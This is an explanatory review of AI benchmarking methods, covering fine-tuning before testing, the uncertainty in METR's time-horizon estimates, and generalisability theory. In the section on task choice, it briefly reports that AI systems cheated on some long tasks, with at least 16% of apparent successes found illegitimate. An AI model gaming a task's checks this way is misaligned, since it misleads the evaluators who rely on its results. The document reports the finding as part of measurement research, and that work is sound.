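Differences in training can make benchmarks disagree as well as agree. If one developer trains a model heavily on maths problems and another concentrates on medicine, each model will lead on its own subject. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this preparation "training on the test task" and argue that it may explain why one family of models seems better than another. They also found that many sudden jumps in ability, including some that the choice of metric cannot explain, largely vanish once every model has had the same preparation.

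Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested how preparing models equally affects agreement between benchmarks. They used 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple choice, and 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Before testing a model on a benchmark, they fine-tuned it (gave it extra training) on practice questions from that benchmark, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

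They measured agreement with Kendall's *τ*, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average *τ* rose from 0.52 without fine-tuning to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed, on average, on the order of 76% of model pairs before fine-tuning and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

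The table compares agreement within each subject with agreement between subjects. The last column gives the average for whichever other subject agreed best.

| Subject | Same subject, before | Same subject, after | Closest other subject, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Common sense | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Question answering | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Science | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
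| Maths | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Medicine | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Fine-tuning made benchmarks agree more within every subject, but mostly did not make the subjects easier to tell apart. Maths was the main exception. Before fine-tuning, the two maths benchmarks agreed less with each other (0.55) than with the common-sense benchmarks (0.64). Afterwards, they agreed more with each other than with the benchmarks in any other subject. Uneven preparation may therefore have hidden a distinct maths ability, although a single pair of benchmarks is weak evidence.

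After fine-tuning, a single dimension accounted for 86% of the variance in scores, and for 93% within one family of models. This is evidence against the idea that uneven practice for the tests creates the general factor, because fine-tuning gave the models equal practice and should then have weakened it. But fine-tuning does not undo a model's earlier training, so models that started with more or better text keep that advantage. The sample also ranges from small versions of GPT-2 (2019) to much larger and newer models, so differences in size and age could still explain much of the agreement.

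The choice of benchmarks may have favoured the method, because Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks that had problems during fine-tuning, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models. But the new rankings do not seem to be just a by-product of fine-tuning. Among models not previously trained to follow instructions, those that predicted text better before fine-tuning also tended to do better on the benchmarks afterwards.

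It may be possible to prepare models equally without a set of practice questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a method that adapts each model by reinforcement learning at test time, with no training data. The method also made the rankings on the two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, agree much more closely.

The main objection is that scores after fine-tuning measure a model's potential, not its present performance. If one model has had more practice in maths than another, it is better at maths today, and a ranking that reflects this is not mistaken. Higher agreement after fine-tuning therefore does not show that the original rankings were wrong.

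Zhang and colleagues accept much of this. In July 2025, they recommended making equal preparation "a default component" of benchmarking for language models. In the 2026 version, they call it "a complementary lens" and say direct testing is still useful for judging models that are ready to use. A hospital that plans to fine-tune a model on thousands of its own records should care about the models' potential. A company that will use a model exactly as released should rank the candidates without fine-tuning, on tasks like its own, even if the ranking differs from one benchmark to the next.

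## How robust are estimates of the length of task that AI can complete?

Researchers have found that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete is growing exponentially, and this finding has held up in most of the checks they have tried. The estimate for any one system is much less certain and could often be off by a factor of two in either direction. Forecasts based on the trend can differ by decades.

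The best-known estimates come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its chart of these estimates is one of the most cited pieces of evidence about the speed of AI progress, so METR and outside statisticians have examined it more closely than most benchmarks.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks. One of the shortest asks which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about 3 seconds. A much longer one is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, which takes about 8 hours. The method has four steps:

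1. Skilled people attempt the tasks while METR times them. They have about five years' experience on average, but they are new to the particular task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in 1 hour and 4 hours give a length of 2 hours. If METR has no usable timing, researchers estimate the length.
2. Each AI system attempts each task about eight times, and a program scores the attempts. If the score is graded, the system has to reach a threshold that represents human performance.
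3. METR fits a curve for each system, relating its chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is logistic:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the system's 50% time horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This resembles item response theory, except that a task's difficulty comes from how long humans take to complete it, not from the AI systems' answers.

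Suppose a system succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of 4-hour tasks. The curve through these two points has *h* = 60 minutes and *β* = 1, so the 50% horizon is one hour and the 80% horizon is 15 minutes. In general, the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). A shallower curve with the same 50% horizon but *β* = 0.8 would have an 80% horizon of about 11 minutes.

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which an AI system is expected to succeed half the time. The system itself usually spends much less time working, and its chance of success varies between tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results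 on the rest.

### How certain is the figure for one system?

METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a later note for METR, one of the 2025 paper's main authors said they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

These intervals come from resampling the tasks and the AI systems' attempts, so they leave out uncertainty about the shape of the curve and the human times. In March 2026, METR examined both, using a larger suite of 228 tasks. The table shows some results for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time.

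| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's usual method | 11 h 59 min |
| Corrected for random error in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same correction | 5 h 20 min |

METR also tried eleven other ways of relating success to task length, including different curves and a simple rolling average. For recent systems, these lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%, mainly because AI systems occasionally fail very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so a few failures make the fitted curve shallower. This tends to shorten the 80% horizon and lengthen the 50% horizon.

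To demonstrate the problem, METR changed Opus 4.6's results to successes on every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. This is a flaw in the method, because doing better on easy tasks should not lower an estimate of what a system can do on hard ones.

METR tested how well different curves predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every AI system did best, but several others did nearly as well, including the one METR usually uses.

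METR's software also mistakenly penalised steep curves until 3 March 2026. Removing the penalty lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the original figure for Opus 4.6 as about 14.5 hours.

The human times are also imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. These errors inflate the horizons of systems that can complete the tasks that appear longest, because those tasks are disproportionately ones whose recorded lengths are too high. To estimate this effect, METR added more random error to the lengths, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. The table shows the resulting corrected figures, but METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

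On the other hand, METR may underestimate horizons because it ignores people's failed attempts. In the 2025 paper, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the tasks longer than about a minute. If someone gives up after three hours, that is some evidence that the task takes more than three hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%. METR leaves them out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, so the right adjustment may be smaller.

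The estimated task length also depends on whose time METR measures. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR therefore recommends thinking of a 2-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in 2 hours.

The 80% horizon is even less certain, partly because it has two reasonable definitions. It could be the length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty, or the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks. The second figure is shorter because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. An independent reanalysis in early 2026 gave one leading system an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes under the first definition and 5 minutes under the second, compared with METR's figure of 42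 minutes. METR researchers replied that their method was closer to the second definition because it pools all tasks of similar length. They added that a more elaborate model of their own gave figures about twice as high as METR's.

### How much depends on the choice of tasks?

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. Only about 15% of the 228 tasks are public. Leaving those out changed most systems' 50% horizons by 5% to 10% but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%.

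This might suggest that Opus 4.6 had trained on the public tasks. Anthropic, its developer, told METR that it had not, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that take people about eight hours. On four of its five tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 between 86% and 100%. METR thinks the improvement is probably genuine. If so, a handful of tasks added nearly five hours to the estimate.

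Estimates were similarly sensitive to the expansion of METR's suite from 170 tasks to 228, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that these changes lowered the estimated horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and raised GPT-5's by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but this had a smaller effect.

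Cheating could inflate the figures too. Metavert describes a METR review that found at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours were illegitimate. METR checks suspicious attempts before it publishes a horizon, so the estimate depends partly on how much cheating it catches.

### Does the trend hold?

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

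The trend can be more robust than the individual estimates because many errors affect all the systems' estimates in the same direction. If the tasks are unusually easy for AI, every system's horizon will be too long. Multiplying all the horizons by the same number moves the line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope.

The close match between the doubling times of 207 and 204 days is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR calculates both horizons from the same fitted curves. If their steepness stays about the same over time, the two horizons must grow at about the same rate. ErnestScribbler's test is more informative because it changes the treatment of the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

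The period and the choice of tasks make a larger difference:

| Tasks | Systems released | Doubling time of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Original 170 tasks | since 2023 | 165 days |
| Expanded suite of 228 tasks | since 2023 | 131 days |
| Original 170 tasks | since 2024 | 109 days |
| Expanded suite of 228 tasks | since 2024 | 89 days |

Horizons multiply by about 4.6 each year if the doubling time is 165 days, and by about 17 if it is 89 days. The new tasks made the estimated trend faster because they lowered the estimates for older systems and raised those for newer ones, so the systems did not all share the same error. METR notes that 131 days is within the interval for the original estimate. But that interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share most of their tasks.

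On SWE-bench Verified, a separate benchmark of software repairs, the length of task that AI can complete doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks for systems released in 2024. Kwa and colleagues suspect the difference arises because SWE-bench Verified relies on annotators' estimates of how long repairs take people, and these seem too short for the easiest repairs. That would understate the length of task that weaker systems can complete and so overstate the growth.

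METR's own suite could have a similar problem. Only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more have been timed with people, and researchers estimated the length of the rest. If those estimates are systematically too high, the time horizons reported for recent systems are too long and the apparent acceleration is exaggerated. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger programmers may also have attempted the harder tasks, which cannot be tested with the public data. This would make hard tasks look shorter than they are and growth look slower than it is.

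Rapid exponential growth on the kind of task METR uses is therefore well supported, but the exact doubling time is uncertain. There is good evidence that growth has been faster since 2023, though how much faster depends on the tasks.

### Does each doubling represent the same progress?

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this by fitting a flexible curve for how difficulty for AI changes with human time, using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The curve rose in a nearly straight line over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI on average, whatever their length.

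When success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, a small improvement can greatly lengthen a system's time horizon. Suppose a system succeeds on 50% of 3-minute tasks and 46% of 30-minute tasks. Its time horizon is 3 minutes. A system that scores four points higher at each length, 54% and 50%, has a horizon of 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

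Their models predicted results on held-out tasks better than a METR-style model on all twelve of their measures, though for most individual systems the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The gains were largest for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, their models and the METR-style model gave nearly the same results, so the flat region gives little reason to doubt recent estimates. But it does mean that part of the earlier growth in time horizons represents less progress than it seems to.

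Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of task length. In Nguyen and Fithian's model, equal steps in ability multiply the odds of success on any given task by the same factor, so the steps on the chart have a consistent meaning.

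Lewis (2026) is more sceptical, arguing in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units like those of a thermometer. Without such units, nobody can establish whether capability is growing exponentially or whether a new model is a big leap. This is a good objection to the idea that a system with twice the horizon is twice as capable. It does not affect the narrower claim that horizons on METR's tasks have doubled, because horizons are measured in human time, which does have equal units.

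### Messier tasks and other kinds of work

Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a task was novel or took place in a changing environment. AI systems did worse on messier tasks than on tidier tasks of the same length, but their performance improved at a similar rate on both. This was a limited test, because a program could score even the messiest tasks in the suite. Most real work isn't scored this way, and METR has found that AI systems do substantially worse when people judge the whole result.

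Time horizons also vary widely between domains, although METR found similar exponential trends in several domains besides software. Horizons in maths were close to those in software, while horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the systems perceived images poorly. A two-hour horizon on METR's suite is therefore weak evidence of how long a task the same system could handle in another field.

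The measure requires AI systems to do worse on tasks that take people longer, so it hardly works in some domains where this relationship is weak. METR found a weak relationship on tasks about understanding videos, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a later study with a similar result for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If success barely depends on length, the fitted curve is almost flat, and a small change in the data can greatly shift the task length at which it crosses 50%.

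### Tasks longer than 16 hours

In May 2026, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. None of the 228 tasks took longer than about 30 hours. When a system succeeds on most of the longest tasks, few failures show where its success rate drops to 50%, so the estimate depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length. Adding long tasks reduces the uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval was 4.4 times the estimate with the original suite and 2.3 times with the expanded one.

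*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026, gives results from a newer suite that includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The 16-hour limit therefore applied to the earlier suite, not to the method in general.

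The accuracy of human times is again in question for the new tasks, because METR estimated how long people would need for the longest ones. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship between task length and difficulty could become flat or steep again beyond the range they studied, and that checks based on a straight line would miss this.

The update also included work that requires judgement, and the models did much worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The working-week figure therefore applies to tasks with checkable results, and does not establish that the same systems can do a week's work in every kind of research.

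### How far can the trend be extended?

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend to estimate when AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Their central estimate was mid-2029 if the long-run trend continued, and 2027 or even late 2026 if the faster recent trend did. The table shows the same extrapolation with three of METR's doubling times, starting from o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and which had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

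| Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 | One-month horizon reached |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 13 hours | December 2028 |
| 131 days | 40 hours | August 2027 |
| 89 days | about 170 hours | November 2026 |

The reported working week is close to the middle row. The match is only approximate because the newer suite contains different tasks, but the long-run trend now looks too slow and the fastest one too fast. Errors in the starting level matter less than errors in the doubling time. If o3's true horizon was half as long as estimated, the one-month date would arrive only one doubling later, or about four months in the middle row.

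All three rows assume steady exponential growth, but the data do not settle whether that will continue. The independent reanalysis that compared the two definitions of the 80% horizon also fitted four growth curves to METR's data: steady exponential growth, two forms of accelerating growth, and growth that levels off. All four curves fitted the past data about equally well. The curve that levels off almost never reached a one-month horizon, while the other three eventually did.

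A METR researcher replied that the comparison had left out the oldest systems, and that some of the curves would probably fit poorly with data going back to 2019. The analyst then added the older data and still found that the curves fit about equally well, although growth had sped up at one point and none of the smooth curves captured this well. METR has also argued against a levelling-off curve because it sees no sign that growth in horizons is slowing. This is weak evidence about the future because, as METR points out, such a curve looks exponential in its early stages.

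Forecasts of what longer horizons will lead to are even more sensitive. METR cites a model from the AI Futures Project that predicts when AI will first be able to automate coding. Changing only its assumption about whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last moves the predicted date from 2028 to 2050.

Forecasts can also be too cautious. One team measured time horizons for AI systems that answer without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the team expected these horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Later in 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is imprecise because the model solved nearly all of the test tasks, but even the bottom of its wider range, 8 minutes, exceeds the 2028 forecast.

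## When does a result on tested tasks support a claim about untested ones?

A result on tested tasks supports a claim about untested ones only if something connects the two sets of tasks. There are three ways to argue for a connection, and each needs its own premise.

| Argument | Premise |
|---|---|
| Sampling | The tested tasks are a random sample of the target tasks |
| Shared mechanism | Whatever produces success on the tested tasks also produces it on the target tasks |
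| Track record | Past results on the tested tasks have predicted results on the target tasks |

Few AI benchmarks satisfy the sampling premise. Of the 445 that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 7.0% relied on random sampling alone, and 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were easy to get. Of the same 445, 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks. Such items may still resemble the target tasks, but that claim needs a supporting argument.

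### Splitting scores by source

Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational tests, estimates how far a result depends on the particular tasks drawn. Suppose many AI systems attempt the same pass-or-fail tasks. Their results vary for four reasons:

- **System variance:** some systems are better on average across all tasks of this kind.
- **Task variance:** some tasks are harder for every system.
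- **System-by-task variance:** each system has its own strengths, so a weaker system sometimes solves a task that defeats a stronger one.
- **Residual variance:** the same system may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

Task variance does not affect a ranking, because all the systems face the same tasks. The generalisability coefficient for a ranking is therefore:

*G* = *V*(system) / [*V*(system) + *V*(system-by-task) / *n* + *V*(residual) / (*n* × *r*)]

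*V* is variance, *n* is the number of tasks and *r* is the number of attempts at each task. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), which applies the theory to the preferences of AI models, describes the coefficient as the share of the observed variance that a new sample of instruments and repeats would reproduce. Here, the new sample is of tasks and attempts.

Suppose the system variance is 0.01, the system-by-task variance is 0.09 and the residual variance is 0.10. With 50 tasks, each tried once, *G* = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0018 + 0.0020) = 0.72.

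| Tasks | Tries at each | Total attempts | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 0.83 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.91 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.96 |

Adding tasks helps more than repeating the same ones, because extra tries reduce only the residual. Even unlimited tries at the same 50 tasks would raise the coefficient only to 0.85. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that tests of human performance also need many tasks because people's strengths vary so much from task to task, and that when people work with an AI, its randomness adds to the number required.

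The same variances give the uncertainty in one system's lead over another. The 95% interval extends about 17 points on either side of the observed lead with 50 tasks tried once, and about 9 points with 200 tasks.

A claim about a system's level, such as "it solves 60% of tasks like these", is harder to support than a ranking, because the evaluator may have drawn an easy set of tasks. Task variance therefore also counts as error for a claim about level. If task variance is 0.05, the coefficient for 50 tasks, each tried once, falls from 0.72 to 0.68.

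These calculations assume that each task provides separate information. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. They found that results on some pairs of items were more strongly correlated than any of their statistical models of ability could explain. A benchmark of 1,000 such items provides less information than 1,000 independent items would.

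Wording is another complication. Jo and Wilson describe a test item as the result of two draws, first of a question and then of a way to phrase it. Benchmark developers usually draw only one phrasing per question. If they write every item in a similar style, adding items will not average out the effect of that style.

### Why more items from one benchmark are not enough

In the example, the system variance of 0.01 came from a single benchmark. Suppose that only 0.006 of it reflects differences between systems that hold across benchmarks that test the same ability. The other 0.004 reflects how well each system suits this benchmark's format, its topics and its authors' habits. An evaluator with data from one benchmark cannot separate the two parts, because a system that suits the benchmark does better on all of it.

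The evaluator would still calculate a coefficient of 0.91 for 200 tasks, and that would be correct for new items from the same benchmark. For a claim about other benchmarks, the 0.004 counts as error, and only adding benchmarks reduces it:

| Tasks, each tried once | Coefficient for other benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 200 from one benchmark | 0.55 |
| Unlimited, from one benchmark | 0.60 |
| 50 from each of 4 benchmarks | 0.75 |
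| 10 from each of 20 benchmarks | 0.84 |

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated these quantities by comparing models on four benchmarks, each run with four scaffolds (the software and instructions around a model). Differences in how models did from one benchmark to another made up 58.8% of the random variance, and the coefficient was only 0.25. It was projected to reach only 0.51 with twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds. However, the 95% interval for the 0.25 ran from 0 to 0.88, so the ranking could be almost worthless or very reliable.

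Hardy and colleagues had far more data, and used what the leaderboard recorded about each model to divide up the variance in scores on six benchmarks. Differences in difficulty between the benchmarks accounted for 43% of the variance, but these do not affect how models rank. About 27% was associated with a model's architecture, contributor or type of training, regardless of the benchmark. Another 15% arose because these characteristics helped more on some benchmarks than on others, and the remaining 15% was unexplained.

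A finding about what improves AI systems can also depend on the benchmark. Larger models did better on average in this dataset, but the standard deviation of the benefit across settings was nearly as large as the average benefit. If the benefits follow a bell curve, larger models would do no better in about one setting in seven. Differences between benchmarks accounted for 30% of the variation in benefit, more than any other single source.

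### Treating the test items as the whole population

Psychologists have argued about this problem since 1973, when Herbert Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". *Fixing the Stimulus-as-a-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (Michael Lewis, 2023) illustrates it with a study of whether people read two types of words, such as nouns and verbs, at different speeds. Researchers time many readers on a sample of each type, then compare the readers' averages. A significant difference is good evidence that new readers would show it on the same words. But the researchers have treated those words as if they were all the nouns and verbs in the language, and another sample of words might give a different result.

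Lewis simulated the error for research on composite faces, which are pictures of a suspect made with a witness's help. Each run drew two sets of ten composites from populations that were equally easy to recognise, and eight simulated participants tried to name the faces in each set. Comparing the participants' averages gave a significant difference in 2,018 of 10,000 runs (20%), when the rate should have been 5%. Comparing the averages for each face gave a significant difference in 462 runs (4.6%). Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found that in extreme cases the false-positive rate can be at least ten times what researchers intend.

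Adding participants makes this worse. Two random sets of faces are never exactly equally easy to name, so a study with enough participants will always detect a difference between them.

Clark recommended a stricter test that allows for both sources of chance. Researchers calculate the usual test statistic once across participants (*F*₁) and once across items (*F*₂), then combine them:

min *F*′ = *F*₁ × *F*₂ / (*F*₁ + *F*₂)

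If *F*₁ is 8 and *F*₂ is 5, both are significant in a study of ordinary size, but min *F*′ is 3.1, which is not significant. Many researchers now fit one statistical model that treats both people and items as random samples.

An AI evaluator can easily mistake a precise result on the tested questions for evidence about untested ones. Someone who runs 50 law questions and 50 medical questions 100 times each will know very precisely how a model does on those 100 questions, but not whether it is better at law than at medicine. Comparing two models on the same questions is safer because the difficulty of the questions cancels out, but system-by-task variance remains, since each model may find different questions hard.

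*The generalizability crisis*, by Tal Yarkoni, extends Clark's argument to tasks, research sites and anything else that researchers mean to generalise over. One example is the finding that people who describe a robber's face in words become worse at recognising it. More than 20 laboratories replicated this with over 2,000 people, but they all used the same video, so the replications do not show whether the effect would occur with a different robber.

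Daniël Lakens and two colleagues replied to Yarkoni in a commentary called *There is no generalizability crisis*. They objected that researchers can't sample from the full set of tasks that might measure a psychological concept, because nobody can define that set. They thought researchers should instead treat a general claim as a conjecture and try to refute it. Their objection is strong against sampling arguments for a broad ability such as reasoning, but weak when the target is a definite list, such as the requests a company's help desk received last year. Trying to refute a general claim about reasoning also requires testing it on different tasks, which is much of what Yarkoni wanted.

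Adam Bear and Jonathan Phillips made a different objection, that tasks often vary systematically rather than randomly. If AI systems fail mainly on long tasks, knowing how length affects performance is more useful than an average over a random mixture of lengths.

### Carrying a finding over through a shared mechanism

If we know why a result occurred, we can ask whether the same causes will be at work elsewhere. In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie discuss a nutrition programme that seemed to work in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, partly by teaching mothers how to feed their children better. A similar programme in Bangladesh had little effect. One explanation is that in many of the Bangladeshi households, men did the shopping and mothers-in-law decided who ate what, so teaching mothers changed less. Cartwright calls the conditions a cause needs to work "support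 factors". More trials in Tamil Nadu would not have revealed the problem, because the support factor was present there.

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out mathematically when researchers can transport a finding from one setting to another. They start with a diagram of what causes what, then mark where the two settings may differ. In the simplest case, the settings differ only in how common each type of case is, and researchers can reweight the results:

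success rate on the target = sum over types of (success rate on that type in the test × share of that type in the target)

For example, system A from the start of this reference solved 50 of 60 short tasks (83%) and 10 of 40 long ones (25%), while system B solved half of each type. On a workload with 20% short tasks and 80% long ones, A should solve 0.2 × 83% + 0.8 × 25% = 37%, and B 50%. A would lead only if more than 43% of the tasks were short. This calculation does not require the test tasks to be a random sample of the workload.

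The forecast of 37% also depends on two other conditions. First, every type of task in the workload must appear in the test, so these results cannot support a forecast for tasks that take a week. Second, each system must have the same success rate on a given type of task in the workload as in the test. If the long tasks in the workload have vaguer instructions than those in the test, and vague instructions cause failures, the forecast will be too high.

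The second condition is particularly doubtful for AI. Designers of tests for people often write several versions of a question by changing surface details, such as the names in a word problem, and keeping the features that make it difficult. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* argues that details which are incidental for people can change the difficulty for an AI, so test designers have to check every version. Tasks that require the same reasoning from a person may therefore not be the same type of task for a model.

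### Leaked items and training toward a test

A model that has seen test questions and answers in its training data can succeed by recalling them, so its success may not come from the same mechanism it would need for new questions. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a certain kind of problem, but has memorised the 30% of test items that leaked. It will score 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 60% = 72% and appear to beat a model that solves 65% and has seen none of the items. Bean and colleagues warn that reusing existing material makes leaks more likely.

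The best way to check whether a model has memorised test items is to write new items of the same kind. In 2024, a team at Scale AI wrote roughly 1,200 school maths problems to match those in the GSM8K benchmark. Some models were up to 8% less accurate on the new problems, but many of the leading models showed little sign of a drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to drop more, which suggests that memorising was part of the cause. Evidence that test items leaked into a model's training data is a reason to test it again, but doesn't prove that it lacks the ability.

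Even if no test questions leak, a developer can weaken the link between test scores and performance on untested tasks by training a model on material that resembles the test. Some of what the model learns will be useful elsewhere, and some will be specific to the test's format and the topics it covers most, but both will raise the score. Giving every model the same practice, as Zhang and colleagues did in their fine-tuning experiments, makes a comparison fairer but does not separate the two kinds of learning.

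In an early example from 1991, Daniel Koretz and colleagues reported on an American school district that had replaced its standardised test. Average maths scores fell by about half a school year when the new test arrived, then recovered over the next few years as teachers got used to it. When the researchers gave pupils the old test again, scores on it had dropped by about half a school year. Much of the apparent progress in maths was therefore specific to the test in use.

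Training can also improve one ability while harming another. After removing the general factor from the leaderboard scores, Hardy and colleagues found that models set up to use a chat template did much better on an instruction-following benchmark but worse on MuSR, which requires reasoning about short stories. Nobody assigned models to these kinds of training at random, so other differences between the models may be responsible. But a developer who saw only the instruction-following scores would not know that the models did worse on MuSR.

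### Brain training and education

Experiments with people can test directly whether improvement on one task carries over to others. In the largest such experiment on brain training, Adrian Owen and colleagues (2010) assigned 11,430 adults to one of three online activities for six weeks. One group practised reasoning and planning, another practised memory, attention and maths, and a control group looked up answers to obscure questions. The volunteers took four tests of reasoning, memory and learning before and after the six weeks.

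Both training groups improved on every task they practised, but there was no evidence that the improvement carried over to the four tests, even where a test closely resembled the practice. The group that trained memory could remember only 0.03 more digits afterwards. Owen and colleagues calculated that, at that rate, remembering one extra digit would take almost four years of training. The control group gained 0.2 digits without any memory training, presumably from taking the test twice.

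Critics thought the training was too light. *Online games training aging brains* reports low compliance in the study. The volunteers completed only about 24 sessions on average, some as short as ten minutes. The paper's own trial of games for older people found a modest improvement in inductive reasoning, but none in working memory span, divided attention or switching between tasks. Some large trials with older adults, including ACTIVE, have reported benefits for everyday activities.

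*Practice makes perfect, but to what end?* tested longer training. For three months, 103 healthy older adults used either a commercial brain-training app or a control activity. The app's users improved on everything they had practised, but gained no more than the control group on separate cognitive tests. A trial of this size could easily miss a benefit smaller than half a standard deviation, so it does not settle whether longer training has a general effect. Owen and colleagues' study was large enough to detect a benefit of less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so it is better evidence that light training has almost no general effect.

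In education, effect sizes depend heavily on who made the test. Alan Cheung and Robert Slavin (2016) compared 645 studies of school programmes and found effects about twice as large on tests made by the researchers as on independent tests (0.40 versus 0.20 standard deviations). Those figures come from different studies, which may have differed in other ways. Slavin and Nancy Madden (2011) avoided this problem by looking at studies that gave the same pupils both kinds of test. In seven maths studies, the average effect was 0.45 on tests of material that only the programme had taught and −0.03 on tests that suited both the programme and comparison groups. In ten reading studies, the figures were 0.51 and 0.06.

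The larger effects may be accurate. A two-week course on fractions might teach fractions well and still barely affect scores on a test of a whole year's maths. But the larger effects support a claim only about the material in the course, and the independent test is needed to show whether pupils became better at maths.

### Relying on a track record

An evaluator can use results on one set of tasks to predict results on another without knowing why the two are related, if earlier systems did similarly on both. Zhu predicted economic benchmark scores from other benchmarks in this way. Doctors reason similarly when they use a surrogate outcome to predict the one they care about.

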